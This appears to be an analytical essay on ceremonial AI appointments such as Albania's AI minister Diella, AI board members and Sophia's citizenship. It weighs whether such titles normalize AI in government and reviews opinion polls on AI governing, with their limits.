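Companies have appointed AI directors for more than a decade, but such directors are still uncommon. Fergana News traces the practice to Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014. A Finnish company added an AI system to a leadership team in 2016. In 2025 the Kazakh fund still advertised SKAI as the first in its region, and a Russian company claimed the world's first fully virtual board. AI directors still make news as "firsts", so people have not yet come to see them as ordinary.

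The robot Sophia is a closer comparison, because a state was involved. Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it had given Sophia citizenship. A few weeks later Shibuya, a district of Tokyo, granted a special residence certificate to a chatbot with the character of a seven-year-old boy. A burst of imitation and much commentary followed, but robots did not acquire the rights of citizens.

IT specialists whom Fergana News consulted called SKAI "a publicity stunt", though one thought such a system could produce useful results if its makers prepared the data well.

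Publicity would also explain what is known about Diella, but an appointment made for publicity can still change what people accept. Sophia's citizenship required nothing further of anyone, whereas Albania's government plans to use AI in real tenders from autumn 2027. By then, people might have forgotten Diella's costume and still find the software less strange than they would have in 2024.

### Whether the title started a useful debate

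Defenders can point to two results. The decrees on Diella gave the opposition something to challenge in the Constitutional Court, and the judges then set out conditions for using AI in public power. Rama also changed his position under criticism, from saying that nobody could corrupt the tenders to saying that a named person must answer for decisions. Ordinary procurement software would probably not have produced either result by the autumn of 2026.

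Much of the debate has missed the more important question of who would write the criteria for a tender, which neither the vote in parliament nor the court case dealt with. The Lowy Institute article cites a description of Diella as "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance. Procurement officers and losing firms are best placed to explain how weights and specifications can favour a bidder, but Diella's title has not brought them much attention.

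It is also hard to credit Diella with the reforms now under way. Albania's bid to join the EU already gave it a strong reason to change its procurement, and SPAK was investigating AKSHI before Diella became a minister. At most, the title probably publicized problems that others had found.

The publicity may also hurt the reform. Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that allegations against AKSHI inevitably affect the credibility of projects such as Diella. People could distrust a sensible tool for detecting suspicious bids more under the name Diella than as an ordinary program.

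### What polls can and can't show

People sometimes cite polls as evidence that the public is ready for AI in office. The best known come from IE University in Spain, which surveyed Europeans in 2019 and 2021, long before Diella. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, included a question about governing.

| Date of survey | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
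|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019, IE University | About 2,500 adults in 8 European countries | Should AI make important decisions about running your country? | 25% in favour |
| January 2021, IE University | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Should your country have fewer members of parliament and give those seats to an AI with access to your data? | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| June 2025, Pew | 5,023 American adults | What role should AI have in decisions about how to govern the country? | About 60% said none |

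The 2019 and 2021 surveys asked very different questions, which may explain why European support seems to have doubled between them. The 2021 question combined AI with a cut in the number of politicians, which is popular by itself. About 70 percent of Italian voters had approved such a cut in a September 2020 referendum, so some of the 59 percent of Italians who supported IE University's idea may have cared more about having fewer politicians than about gaining an AI. The national samples were also small, at around 250 people each. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the 56 percent support in Estonia could have been a minority in the whole population. In Britain, 69 percent were opposed.

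The Pew survey shows that people's answers depend a great deal on the job AI would do. About 70 percent of the same Americans thought AI should have at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. They seem quite willing to let a program flag suspicious cases but much less willing to let it govern, a difference that a single question about "AI in government" would hide.

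Familiarity with AI doesn't always make people more comfortable with it. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, more people used AI, but the share who felt worried about it had risen from 49 to 62 percent. This is evidence against the simplest version of normalization, in which people accept whatever they see often enough. It isn't conclusive, because people can worry about AI and still stop resisting it.

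None of these polls measured the effect of an AI title. To do that, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after an appointment, both in that country and in a similar one without an AI appointee. Suppose 30 percent of Albanians had accepted having an AI award public contracts in early 2025 and 38 percent did so in 2026, while support in North Macedonia rose from 28 to 33 percent. The title could then account for about 3 points of Albania's 8-point rise, by the difference-in-differences method. Even that estimate would mix the effects of Diella's appointment and the arrests at AKSHI three months later.

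No published survey is known to have done this in Albania, the Emirates or Kazakhstan. Researchers can no longer find out what Albanians thought in August 2025, unless an older survey happened to include a suitable question. They could still measure the effect of the software itself by asking people now whether an AI should advise on tenders, score them or award them, and asking the same people again after the software arrives. The first answers would come from people who had already lived with an AI minister for more than a year.
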